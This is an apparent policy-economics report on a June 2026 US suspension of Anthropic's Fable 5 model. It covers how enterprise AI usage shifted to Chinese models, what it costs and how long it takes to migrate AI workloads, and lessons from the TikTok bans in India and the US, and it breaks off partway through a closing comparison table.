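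Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports a much bigger change, with Chinese models handling 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the number at the end of May and 78% more than American models. But the platform was growing quickly, so use of Chinese models could rise much faster than their share of the total. The sources also count tokens differently. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* gives a total of 47.1 trillion tokens for the week ending 15 June, while *Quantitative Analysis* gives 29 trillion. The lower total may omit less popular models as well as the answers that models generate.

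### The order or GLM-5.2?

Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.2 within a day of the order, according to AI Central, and developers could use it through OpenRouter and Vercel from 16 June. For the three days before that, neither Fable 5 nor GLM-5.2 was available. If the order alone had sent many users to Zhipu AI during that time, they would have had to use an older GLM model.

Use of GLM fell from its usual 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. Weekends are normally quieter, but Monday was also about 20% below the average. On Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 became available, the total jumped to 262 billion, and on Wednesday it reached 600 billion. Most of Tuesday's requests still went to the older GLM-5.1. *Quantitative Analysis* cannot establish whether developers were trying that model by hand or their software was redirecting requests automatically.

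The timing fits the release much better than the order. The order may still have contributed, because some companies may have needed a few days to choose a replacement, and GLM-5.2 was available by then. Zhipu AI also used the suspension in its advertising, posting that frontier intelligence should not be subject to sudden withdrawal. Gordon notes that the company's shares rose by over 30% the following Monday. The order may therefore have led more people to try a model that was already attractive.

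GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's figures, and about a tenth as much as Fable 5, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. It used roughly as many tokens per task as Opus 4.8, so its lower price per token also meant a lower cost per task. 赵 reports that it scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 75.1 for Opus 4.8. On the harder SWE-Marathon test, it scored 13 compared with 26 for Opus 4.8.

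A good, cheap model can grow quickly even when no American model is suspended. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Kimi K3's daily volume on Vercel's gateway tripled between its launch week and the last week of July. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens had already risen from under 1% to 17% in May, before Fable 5 existed, according to Vercel (2026).

Many of GLM-5.2's first users were probably only testing it. According to Quartz (2026), a Vercel executive told CNBC that the model's daily tokens grew about 27-fold and its number of customers about 80-fold in its first full week. Daily tokens per customer therefore fell by about two-thirds, which would be unlikely if customers were moving a large amount of existing work to the model.

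### Before and after the suspension

American companies had been moving work to Chinese models since the winter. Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Chinese models' share across the whole platform is higher because OpenRouter also has many users outside the United States.

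AI Central's *The Undercut* places the 46% peak in June, which might suggest that the order had some effect. But Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* gives a 63% share for the first week of July and about 58% later that month. The two sources may define American companies or Chinese models differently. If their figures are comparable, American companies' use of Chinese models jumped in the week Fable 5 came back.

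Vercel's figures cover a longer period and include spending, which it calculates from the providers' list prices.

| Vercel's gateway | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, share of tokens | Under 1% | 17% | 22.6% | About 25% |
| Open-weight models, share of spending | Under 4% | Under 4% | Under 4% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, share of spending | About 61% | 65% | 61% | 65% |

DeepSeek grew most before the suspension. Open-weight models more than doubled their share of spending in July, after the suspension, when Fable 5 was available all month. Their share of tokens also kept rising, from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). If users had switched only because Fable 5 was unavailable, their return should have slowed or reversed this growth.

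Anthropic's share of spending fell by 4 percentage points in June while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, so some customers who left Anthropic may have chosen another American company. The fall could also be ordinary variation, since Anthropic's share was about as low in April. Spending can also understate a move to cheaper models. Work that cost $100 on Fable 5 would cost about $10 on GLM-5.2 if it used the same number of tokens, so a modest rise in spending on Chinese models could reflect a larger shift in usage.

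A second government intervention makes the end of the period harder to interpret. AI Central reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a restricted preview with about 20 approved organisations before its public release on 9 July. During that time, customers looking for the newest American model had fewer choices than Anthropic's suspension alone would have left them.

### A small and price-sensitive market

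OpenRouter's users are an unusual sample of AI customers. Tunguz calculates in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that 84% of the tokens on the platform go to models that aren't state of the art. The six models that handle most of the traffic offer about 77% of the best performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. People who choose these models were unlikely to be paying for Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens, compared with $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

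OpenRouter is also small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualised revenue in July at $140 million. With a fee of about 5%, that implies users spend roughly $2.8 billion a year on models through the platform, a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue by thezvi's figures.

Most businesses don't use such a platform. Ramp, which processes business expenses, found that 6.1% of its customers with any AI spending paid for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon would not appear in OpenRouter's data, whether it waited for Fable 5, returned to Opus 4.8 or switched to OpenAI.

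### How much of the shift came from the order?

There is no clear evidence that the order added to the long rise of Chinese models among American companies. The order could explain, as a rough upper limit, about half of GLM's gain of about 6 points on OpenRouter, if all 3.1 points that Anthropic lost after launch week had gone to GLM.

It is more realistic to assume that GLM drew users from every shrinking company in proportion to its loss. Anthropic accounted for 22% of the 13.8 points that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, MiniMax and Tencent lost together, so on this assumption it also accounted for about 22% of GLM's gain. Some of those users would have left anyway for a cheaper model, so the order itself probably caused less than a fifth of the gain, and the daily figures for 13 to 15 June are consistent with it having caused none.

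This estimate leaves out customers Anthropic might otherwise have gained. Fable 5 was growing fast when the order arrived, and without the suspension it might have raised Anthropic's share of OpenRouter to, say, 25% by the end of June. In that case, the company would have lost more than 7 points to the order, and a comparison with launch week would miss most of that loss. Four days of sales are too few to predict how far the growth would have gone.

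### Why this was no test of an industry-wide order

An industry-wide order would have removed the models that Fable 5's users presumably turned to. In June, Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients. GPT-5.5 and Google's models also remained available. Earlier OpenRouter data on Anthropic's Sonnet models suggest that users tend to stay within a model family.

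The proportional rule from the earlier example gives very different predictions for a single model depending on the data used. Chinese companies held about two-thirds of OpenRouter's prompt tokens in launch week, so the rule predicts that at least two-thirds of the displaced use would go abroad if nobody stopped using AI. Open-weight models had less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway, so the rule predicts under 5% with that data. Vercel's spending data probably represents Fable 5's customers better than OpenRouter's token data, because those customers had just chosen one of the most expensive models on the market.

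The suspension was also short, and customers had reason to expect this because Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding the day it arrived and said it was working to restore access. A three-month order against every American provider would give companies much more reason to pay for a replacement and leave them fewer domestic models to choose from. The shift to foreign providers could therefore be far larger than any in the June data.

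### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments drew a stronger lesson from the episode than the usage data justified. Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this could happen with overreliance on certain models and that it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. His concern was reasonable even if few Canadians had used Fable 5, because the next order might cover a model that a government department depended on.

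Axios also cites the European Union's plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. The EU launched the plan in early June, before the order, though the suspension gave supporters a good example. South Korea had also already started a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. After the order, Sung Kim, who founded the Korean AI company Upstage, said the country should become as self-reliant as it could.

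Gordon reports that Japan's first response was instead to suggest turning to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. OpenAI would give Japan a second supplier, but it is subject to the same American government and could receive the same letter. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected companies and governments to explore models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the Chinese laboratories until Washington explained its criteria.

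The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with security concerns affecting the United States and its allies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, since users can run them with relatively little risk. But he thought no other country had enough data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

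Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models as a hedge. They think most countries can't realistically train their own frontier models, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such systems.

Businesses gave price as their main reason for switching. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, said in late June that moving work to GLM and Kimi had helped cut its AI spending nearly in half. *US firms' growing adoption highlights rising competitiveness of Chinese AI models*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also ranks cost first and American restrictions second, although the newspaper would gain from blaming Washington.

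The research firm Gartner nevertheless told its clients to treat government intervention as an operational risk, alongside a supplier's own failures. A company that follows this advice may keep buying American models and test a foreign one as a backup. Such tests would barely show in the usage data for June or July, but they could let the company switch to the foreign model much faster after the next order.

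## How quickly can companies move their AI work to another provider?

A company can redirect a simple AI task to another provider within hours, but it may need months to move a system that handles customers' data or works through many steps on its own. Testing and approval take much longer than changing the software. A suspension order could also come with very little warning. The June 2026 order took effect the same evening, whereas when OpenAI retired two models in 2025, it gave customers a year's notice for one and three months' for the other.

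### Moving one workload

Verint, an American customer-service software company, had to replace Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku when the model approached retirement. Verint used it to answer questions, mainly for call-centre staff, based on clients' documents. The model handled about 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose a successor.

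To move to another provider, a company has to connect its software to the new provider's programming interface, which defines how the software sends requests to a model and receives answers. This step takes hours at most if the new provider accepts the old format. According to Sacra's *DeepSeek OpenAI Compatibility Tradeoff*, developers can keep OpenAI's software kit and switch to DeepSeek by changing a web address and a model name. DeepSeek also accepts requests in Anthropic's format.

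The company then has to check its prompts, the standing instructions that its software sends with each request. Verint's old prompt worked well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. But Verint rejected OpenAI's two open-weight models because they couldn't consistently answer in XML, the strict format that Verint's software needs. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the developers added examples to the prompt.

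Other studies of prompts moved to a new model had mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of others by 1.4% on average in a language-reasoning test. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers improved the second model's results on chess puzzles and 16 made them worse.

Switching models can break a product even when the new model does only slightly worse on tests. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database searches, tried two newer OpenAI models with its old prompts. They passed 98% and 97.3% of the tests, all of which the original model had passed. Each customer question requires 33 model calls on average, so if one call in 1,000 failed independently and each failure spoiled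 the answer, about 3% of answers would be wrong. New prompts raised the newer GPT-4.1 model's pass rate to 100%. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months and later ones took a couple of weeks, probably because it had built a reusable set of test questions.

Verint tested its candidate models on several hundred questions, and people graded 146 answers to check the automatic grader. On the company's own questions, Qwen3-32B answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points. That is encouraging, but Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, and a company that lost the best current model would be much less likely to find a better replacement.

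Fine-tuned models take more work to move. A fine-tuned version of a closed model normally stays on the provider's servers, so the customer has to train a new one from its own examples. *Don't Start Over* (2026) tested a shortcut for a narrower problem, moving personalised prompts from one open model to another. This worked better than retraining from scratch, even across a chain of five models.

The company also needs a security review, a contract, and approval for the new provider to process personal data. Verint did much of this first, considering only models that had passed its checks for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. The table gives rough estimates for a mid-sized company. Some of the steps can overlap.

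| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Change the interface | Hours |
| Adapt the prompts | Days to weeks |
| Rerun the tests | Days if good tests exist, otherwise weeks or months |
| Recreate fine-tuned versions | Days to weeks |
| Reconnect tools and agents | Weeks |
| Complete security, contract and data-protection approval | Weeks to months |

### Why agents are harder to move

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. An agent's harness is the software that connects its model to these tools. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in several harnesses. The results for one harness, OpenHands, show what might happen if a company replaced only the model.

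| Model in OpenHands | General command-line use | Professional tasks | Difficult command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 54% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 52% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 51% | 39% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56% | 51% | 3% |

A company that replaced Claude with DeepSeek would get a model that scores only 2 points lower on the professional tasks but 54 points lower on the difficult command-line tasks. GLM-5.3 would be a much better substitute for the difficult work, though it still scores 16 points below Claude.

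Some of these losses come from a poor match between model and harness. Kimi K3 often left out required information when it tried to edit a file, and OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same error. Kimi K3's score on the difficult tasks rose from 11% to 29% in another harness, openJiuwen. Switching from OpenHands to a harness called PI lowered Claude's score from 57% to 30% but raised GPT-6 Astra's from 49% to 60%. A company may therefore have to replace the harness along with the model.

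Other results suggest this isn't always necessary. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness for an OpenAI model and then used it with six other models. All six improved, GLM-5 the most. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's success rate ranged from 70% to 92% across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than 1 point. If newer GLM models also perform about the same across harnesses, they may be relatively easy to add to an existing system.

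Firetiger, a company whose agents investigate software failures, narrowed the performance gap between DeepSeek and Claude before switching some of its agents. *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything* reports that DeepSeek's model first completed 65% of test tasks, or 80% with its reasoning mode on, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek often missed the indirect effects of a change to a program, so Firetiger told it to list everything that depended on the changed code but wasn't part of the change. After further changes to prompts and tool descriptions, Firetiger moved three types of agent to DeepSeek and cut their annual cost from $606,000 to $231,000.

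A company also has to hand over unfinished work to the new model, both when it switches and when it returns after the suspension. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested swapping models partway through linked shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. Weaker models generally did better when they were given a stronger model's history, but stronger models did worse when given a weaker one's, partly because they seemed to copy its habits. Summarising the weaker model's history reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. A company that used a weaker model during a suspension should probably give the returning model a summary of that work rather than the full history.

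### Gateways and spare providers

A model gateway is software that sits between a company's programs and the AI models they use, and lets an administrator choose which model handles their requests. Without a gateway, engineers may have to change dozens of programs separately to switch models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses a gateway to try Chinese models as the default for its engineers, who can still choose others.

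The gateway makes it easier to switch to either a foreign or a domestic model, because the administrator changes the same setting for both. During a suspension, this would help a company move to a domestic fallback model, but it could also increase leakage to foreign providers. Some gateways offer less choice, such as the one AWS (2026) describes for Anthropic's own applications. It controls logins, access and spending, so it is more useful for managing Claude than for switching to another model.

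Even with a gateway, a company has to test the new model. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, found that a model from a new family fell below the passing score and that switching to one would probably require adjusting the routing too. Still, common interfaces seem to speed up adoption. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) describes OpenRouter as having relatively low technical barriers to switching. Fradkin found that new models there gain users rapidly and then level off within weeks.

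Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that 69% of companies in its data already used three or more AI models, according to IT Brief Australia's *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (2026). Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that the share of companies using OpenAI fell from 75% to 63% in a year, while the shares using Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude rose by 20 and 23 percentage points. These shares overlap because one company can use several providers.

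Using several models is weaker protection against a suspension than it sounds. A company's three models could all come from OpenAI, and an American industry-wide order would cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike. The Azure data described earlier show that companies with several models usually do most of their work on one, so they may not have tested their second model much on important tasks.

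### Price or fear of being cut off?

Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant for email and calendars, is the best-documented company to have moved to a Chinese model. Its Anthropic bill was larger than its payroll, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In June, chief executive Flo Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. But Škvorc, a Lindy engineer, writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that most of the traffic moved in May and June, and that users could still select Claude Sonnet. Costs on the work that moved fell by about 90%.

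Škvorc says changing the model's name was easy and the work was in proving that users would still trust the assistant. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, passed tests on stored tasks but failed with real users, one of whom compared the change to brain surgery. Lindy then gave DeepSeek to a small share of users and gradually increased that share. It also tracked whether people kept using the product, which took at least several weeks to judge.

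Crivello said he would return if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. Coinbase announced its trial of Chinese models on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, but its motive was to save money, according to Trivium China's *US tech firms is cost-optimizing AI spend with Chinese models* (2026). The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* says the company had moved to these models, but its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described the change as an experiment, according to Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology chief of the delivery company DoorDash praised Moonshot AI's model for its quality and price, and that Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with Chinese models.

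After the June order, Baker McKenzie suggested that companies consider using several models so that they have backups, but warned that this could be costly and inefficient. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government asking it to restore access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A former White House cyber official told the outlet that a blunt restriction could lead people to work around it through less transparent channels.

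Leakage from the order includes companies that had only tested a foreign backup, for fear of losing access, and then switch to it during the suspension, but not companies that had already switched to a foreign provider to save money.

Price may also become a weaker reason to switch to Chinese models. Straight Arrow News' *China weighs pulling AI models as US reliance comes into focus* cites a Citi estimate of 18 cents per million tokens for Chinese models and $4 for comparable American ones. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI each sold a budget model for 10 cents per million input tokens, according to Future AGI's *Evaluating Cheap Frontier Models in 2026* (2026). If an order covered only the most capable models, companies could still buy these budget models as fallbacks.

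### What keeps companies from foreign providers?

Some companies can't choose a foreign provider even if its model performs well. The American order to remove DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies could deter contractors from using DeepSeek if they use the same software for government and private clients. Data-location rules can also exclude a provider whose servers are in the wrong country. Verint rejected many models partly because it could not keep clients' data in the required regions at a reasonable cost.

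Banks, insurers and hospitals also have to satisfy their regulators. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to plan how they would leave suppliers that support critical functions. Such a plan should make switching faster, but the company must still assess the new supplier before signing a contract.

The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider, and it probably covers many hosted AI services. Since September 2025, providers have had to let customers start switching with no more than two months' notice, and providers must normally complete the transfer within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge switching fees. These rules help a customer recover its data and end its old contract, but do little to shorten the testing and approval of a new model.

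The effect on a company's reputation is harder to measure. Clients may object to a Chinese model because of censorship, espionage or possible hidden flaws, even if the company has found none of these problems. Crivello would ban the Chinese models his company uses, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate*. A start-up can consistently support a rule that applies to everyone while avoiding the disadvantage of following it alone.

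Running an open-weight model on domestic servers avoids several of these obstacles. Lindy's DeepSeek model runs on an American company's servers in the United States, so customers' emails don't have to go to DeepSeek in China. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement partly because it could offer the model in every region it needed, including by hosting it itself. A company with its own copy also keeps it if the Chinese government restricts later releases. Chinese officials and AI companies were discussing such restrictions in 2026, according to Straight Arrow News.

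A ban on the model itself still applies if a company hosts it domestically, and clients may still object to where it came from. The company also needs suitable hardware or a hosting provider. Škvorc found that the same model scored differently with different hosts, perhaps because some used a compressed version. The government can also reach a domestic host more easily than a server in China, so a suspension order or a later US limit on Chinese models could prevent domestic hosting.

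### Move, wait or work by hand?

Suppose a mid-sized insurer uses a suspended model to translate documents, answer customers' questions and check claims. It can let the translations wait, hire temporary staff to answer customers and pay its claims staff overtime. It could also move each workload to a foreign provider. The figures below are invented, and the weekly costs are on top of the insurer's normal spending.

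| | Translating documents | Answering customers | Checking claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly cost without AI | $2,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Time needed to move | 1 week | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |
| One-off cost of moving | $5,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Weekly extra cost after moving | $0 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Moving pays after | 3.5 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 41 weeks |

The insurer pays the weekly cost without AI until the move is complete. The length of suspension at which moving becomes cheaper is therefore:

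break-even length = time to move + one-off cost ÷ (weekly cost without AI − weekly extra cost after moving)

For customer questions, this is 6 + 50,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 10.5 weeks. In a two-week suspension, the insurer postpones translation and does the other two jobs by hand. In a three-month suspension, it moves translation and customer questions but keeps checking claims by hand. In a year-long suspension, it moves all three.

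If the insurer already has a gateway and an approved foreign backup, it might move customer questions in one week for $10,000, and moving would pay off after about two weeks instead of 10.5. An older model from its current provider could offer a similar advantage, since the insurer may already have the necessary contract and approvals. Good domestic fallbacks could therefore reduce leakage most in the first weeks, while foreign providers are still going through security reviews.

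The insurer also has to guess how long the order will last. If officials announce four weeks and then extend the order twice by four weeks, a six-week move may never seem worth starting. The insurer would then spend $144,000 on temporary staff over the 12 weeks, compared with $128,000 if it had started moving on the first day. After that, it would probably start the security review as soon as the next order arrived, whatever end date officials announced.

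## Where do people go when a popular app is banned in their country?

An individual can replace an app in minutes, without the contracts and security reviews that slow a company down. People seem to have shifted most of their TikTok use to large American apps they already knew, both when India banned TikTok in 2020 and when it shut down in the United States for about 14 hours in January 2025. Some Americans also rushed to RedNote, another Chinese app, but few stayed.

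Both governments acted against a foreign app, whereas an industry-wide AI suspension would remove domestic systems and might leave foreign ones running. The two cases are therefore a poor guide to how many people would choose a foreign AI provider, but they are more useful for understanding why users switch and why they return.

### India's ban and how it worked

India blocked 59 apps on 29 June 2020, after Indian and Chinese troops clashed violently on their border. The government's press office cited complaints that some apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad (PIB, *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps*, 2020). Linklaters' *Chinese apps banned as border tensions rise* describes the order as interim, so users couldn't know at first how long it would last. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021, by which time it covered 220 apps.

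TikTok had 200 million users in India, according to Caixin's *What Will Chinese Apps Do After India Ban?* (2020). A marketing executive quoted in Storyboard18's *TikTok remains banned in India* gives a figure of 120 to 150 million monthly users. The higher figure may include people who signed up but rarely opened the app.

Google and Apple removed all 59 apps from their Indian stores within days, which stopped new installations but left existing copies on people's phones. Indian network operators did not block those copies, according to Gosain's *App Servers not ISPs are Blocking App Usage in India*. The study tested 160 apps that had disappeared from Indian stores, and 136 still worked when the researchers installed them from other websites. Most of the others refused connections from Indian internet addresses, so a VPN was enough to reach them. Seven, including TikTok, also read the country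 code on the phone's SIM card. To use TikTok, a person in India had to remove the SIM card and connect through a VPN, which few people would do to watch short videos.

TikTok itself therefore carried out the most effective part of the enforcement. Gosain suggests that the banned companies cooperated because they hoped to return, but he can't explain why they kept cooperating after the ban became permanent.

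### Where Indian users went

Some users first tried similar apps. Nikkei Asian Review's *Indian apps soar after ban on China’s TikTok, WeChat and Baidu* (2020) cites estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower that combined downloads of Roposo, Zili and Dubsmash rose by 155% in the three weeks after the block, compared with the three weeks before. Roposo is Indian and Dubsmash was based in New York, but Zili belonged to the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, so some Indians replaced one Chinese app with another during a border conflict with China.

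American companies soon took over TikTok's market in India. Instagram launched Reels, its copy of TikTok, there within a week of the ban, and Google followed with YouTube Shorts, according to ABC17 News' *What happened when the world's most populous nation turned off TikTok*. The Indian apps Moj and MX TakaTak attracted users and investors but couldn't match the Americans' money and reach. India is now the largest market for both YouTube, with almost 500 million monthly users, and Instagram, with 362 million (WRAL's *What Happened When India Pulled the Plug on TikTok*). Mishra, Yan and Schroeder found intense nationalist rhetoric in 6,388 Indian Twitter posts about the ban, but national feeling wasn't enough to keep the Indian apps competitive.

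Those totals include years of ordinary growth. The economist John List, an expert witness for Instagram's owner, Meta, in an American antitrust case, tried to isolate the effect of the ban. He compared India with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that had tracked India's usage before the ban. Two weeks into the ban, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook, while time in the control had fallen. After nine months, time on Facebook was up by more than 60% in India and unchanged in the control. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and about 25% in the control, so Indians were spending twice as much time there as expected from the control.

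Meta wanted to show that it competed with TikTok, so a large estimate helped its case. The nine-month Instagram figure also includes the effect of Reels, which Meta might eventually have launched in India even without the ban. The early rise on Facebook is easier to attribute to TikTok's disappearance, because Reels started on Instagram.

In *Blocking the Giants*, Sun (2024) studied which apps gained from the ban. Sun matched 29 of the banned apps with data from Apple's store and followed 12,264 competitors that remained legal, using a language model to measure how closely each competitor's description resembled those of the banned apps. The most similar tenth of competitors each gained about 0.004 percentage points of market share, roughly eight times as much as the others. Sun found no such pattern in the United States or the rest of the world, so the pandemic is an unlikely explanation.

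This is further evidence against proportional substitution. But the paper covers only iPhone users, a small minority in India. It also gives two figures for the banned apps' average loss, 0.2 percentage points in the text and 0.70 in a table. Its comparison between similar and dissimilar apps is therefore more reliable than any estimate of the total that moved.

Video creators found it harder to switch apps than viewers did. Sahil Kumar, a folk dancer, had more than 1.5 million followers on TikTok. Four years after India banned the app, he had 94,000 on Instagram, according to the South China Morning Post's *India's influencers still struggle 4 years after TikTok ban*.

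### Fourteen hours without TikTok in the United States

In April 2024, Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and TikTok switched off its American service the next evening. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sees many of the address lookups that apps need to connect. Its *TikTok ban takes hold* reports that lookups for TikTok and other ByteDance services fell by as much as 85% compared with a week earlier.

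TikTok began restoring service around midday on 19 January, after President-elect Trump had assured its suppliers that they wouldn't face penalties. The next day, as president, he postponed enforcement by 75 days. In late 2025, ByteDance agreed to transfer majority control of the US business to American investors, and the legal ban ended in January 2026.

Most of the people who lost TikTok for those 14 hours turned to American apps. YouTube tracked users who tried to open TikTok, found it unavailable and opened something else within five minutes. Apart from the Chrome browser, they spent the most time on Facebook, followed by Instagram and YouTube. Americans spent 58% to 72% more time on Instagram, depending on the measure, and 10% to 12% more on Facebook than on earlier weekends.

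TikTok returned almost as quickly as it had disappeared. By midnight on 20 January, lookups were only 7% below their level before the shutdown, according to Cloudflare's *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* (2025). This happened even though Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores until 13 February, so removal from the stores alone had little effect on existing users in the first days. It would probably have more effect over a year, as people replaced their phones and old versions stopped working.

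### How many people stayed on RedNote?

The rush to RedNote, known in China as Xiaohongshu, started before the shutdown. The web traffic company Similarweb estimated that RedNote had about 300,000 daily American users in early January, fewer than 700,000 on Sunday 12 January and 3.4 million the next day, as reported in Reuters' *Chinese app RedNote gains millions of US users this week*. The app topped Apple's chart of free downloads although it had no usable English interface, according to DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu's brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025). Many newcomers called themselves "TikTok refugees". People who only wanted short videos had easier choices in English, so protest and curiosity probably explain much of the rush.

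TikTok's daily American users fell by only 2.1% that week, to about 82.2 million, according to Similarweb figures in West Hawaii Today's *Chinese app RedNote gained millions of US users this week* (2025). TikTok lost about 1.8 million users while RedNote gained about 3.1 million, so many of RedNote's newcomers must have still been using TikTok.

Estimates of the peak are hard to reconcile. TechNode's *Xiaohongshu’s US user base plummets amid TikTok ban suspension* (2025) also cites Similarweb but gives a peak of 32.5 million daily users, nearly ten times the 13 January figure, followed by a fall to 16.25 million on 20 January. Sensor Tower's data show a fall of only 17% over the following days compared with the previous week. RedNote clearly lost users once TikTok returned, but the 32.5 million figure is too uncertain to rely on.

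A month later, RedNote had kept few of its new users. Its downloads fell by 91% in the five days after TikTok returned to the app stores, and its daily users were about a quarter above their earlier level, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Star's *Rednote fades as TikTok doubles downloads on return to iPhones* (2025). If the earlier level was Similarweb's figure of 300,000, RedNote had gained about 75,000 daily users, or less than 0.1% of TikTok's daily American audience.

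DianDian Data, which sells app statistics, gives a more favourable figure of more than 2.8 million daily RedNote users outside China in late October 2025. The United States accounted for a fifth of RedNote's monthly downloads during the surge. If Americans also made up a fifth of those daily users, about 560,000 of them were using RedNote each day, still under 1% of TikTok's audience.

Weak social ties help explain why so few stayed. TikTok users left their old followings behind when they moved and built loose connections through hashtags such as #HelloFromAmerica, according to *Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion-Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (2025). *Discipline and Resistance* (2025) quotes a user who opened the app after a while and found hardly any foreigners left. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) concludes that politically driven moves tend to be unstable and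 that interacting with others is a key reason users stay.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A ban also changes the value of the alternatives, because everyone has to leave at once. To measure this effect, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27, shortly before the American shutdown, for the smallest payment they would accept to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks. Participants answered for three situations: TikTok stayed available, they alone gave it up, or the government banned it for everyone. The researchers selected some participants to carry out the deal for real money, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

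The table compares the second and third situations with the first. Each figure is the share of people who valued the other app more, minus the share who valued it less, in percentage points.

| Other app | The participant alone leaves TikTok | Everyone loses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | +13.9 | +48.1 |
| YouTube | +24.4 | +41.8 |
| Snapchat | −0.7 | +14.8 |

Snapchat, which people mostly use to message friends, became a substitute for TikTok only when a person's friends would be leaving TikTok too. In a follow-up survey, expecting friends to join mattered most for Snapchat, while expecting video makers to join mattered most for YouTube. ProMarket argues that governments could deliberately use this effect to weaken dominant platforms, since a ban solves the problem that nobody wants to move first.

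What people say they would accept is only indirect evidence of what they would do. Bursztyn and colleagues also followed more than 800 Chicago students who together limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day. For every 10 minutes they gave up, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, a replacement rate of 86%. Earlier studies of people who gave up an app individually found rates between 9% and 41%. The student study had no control group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

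### What carries over to AI assistants?

Four conditions seem to have decided where people went and whether they came back.

| Condition | India, 2020 | United States, 2025 | Suspension of AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready substitute | American apps at once, copies of TikTok within days | The same American apps | Fallback models and foreign assistants |
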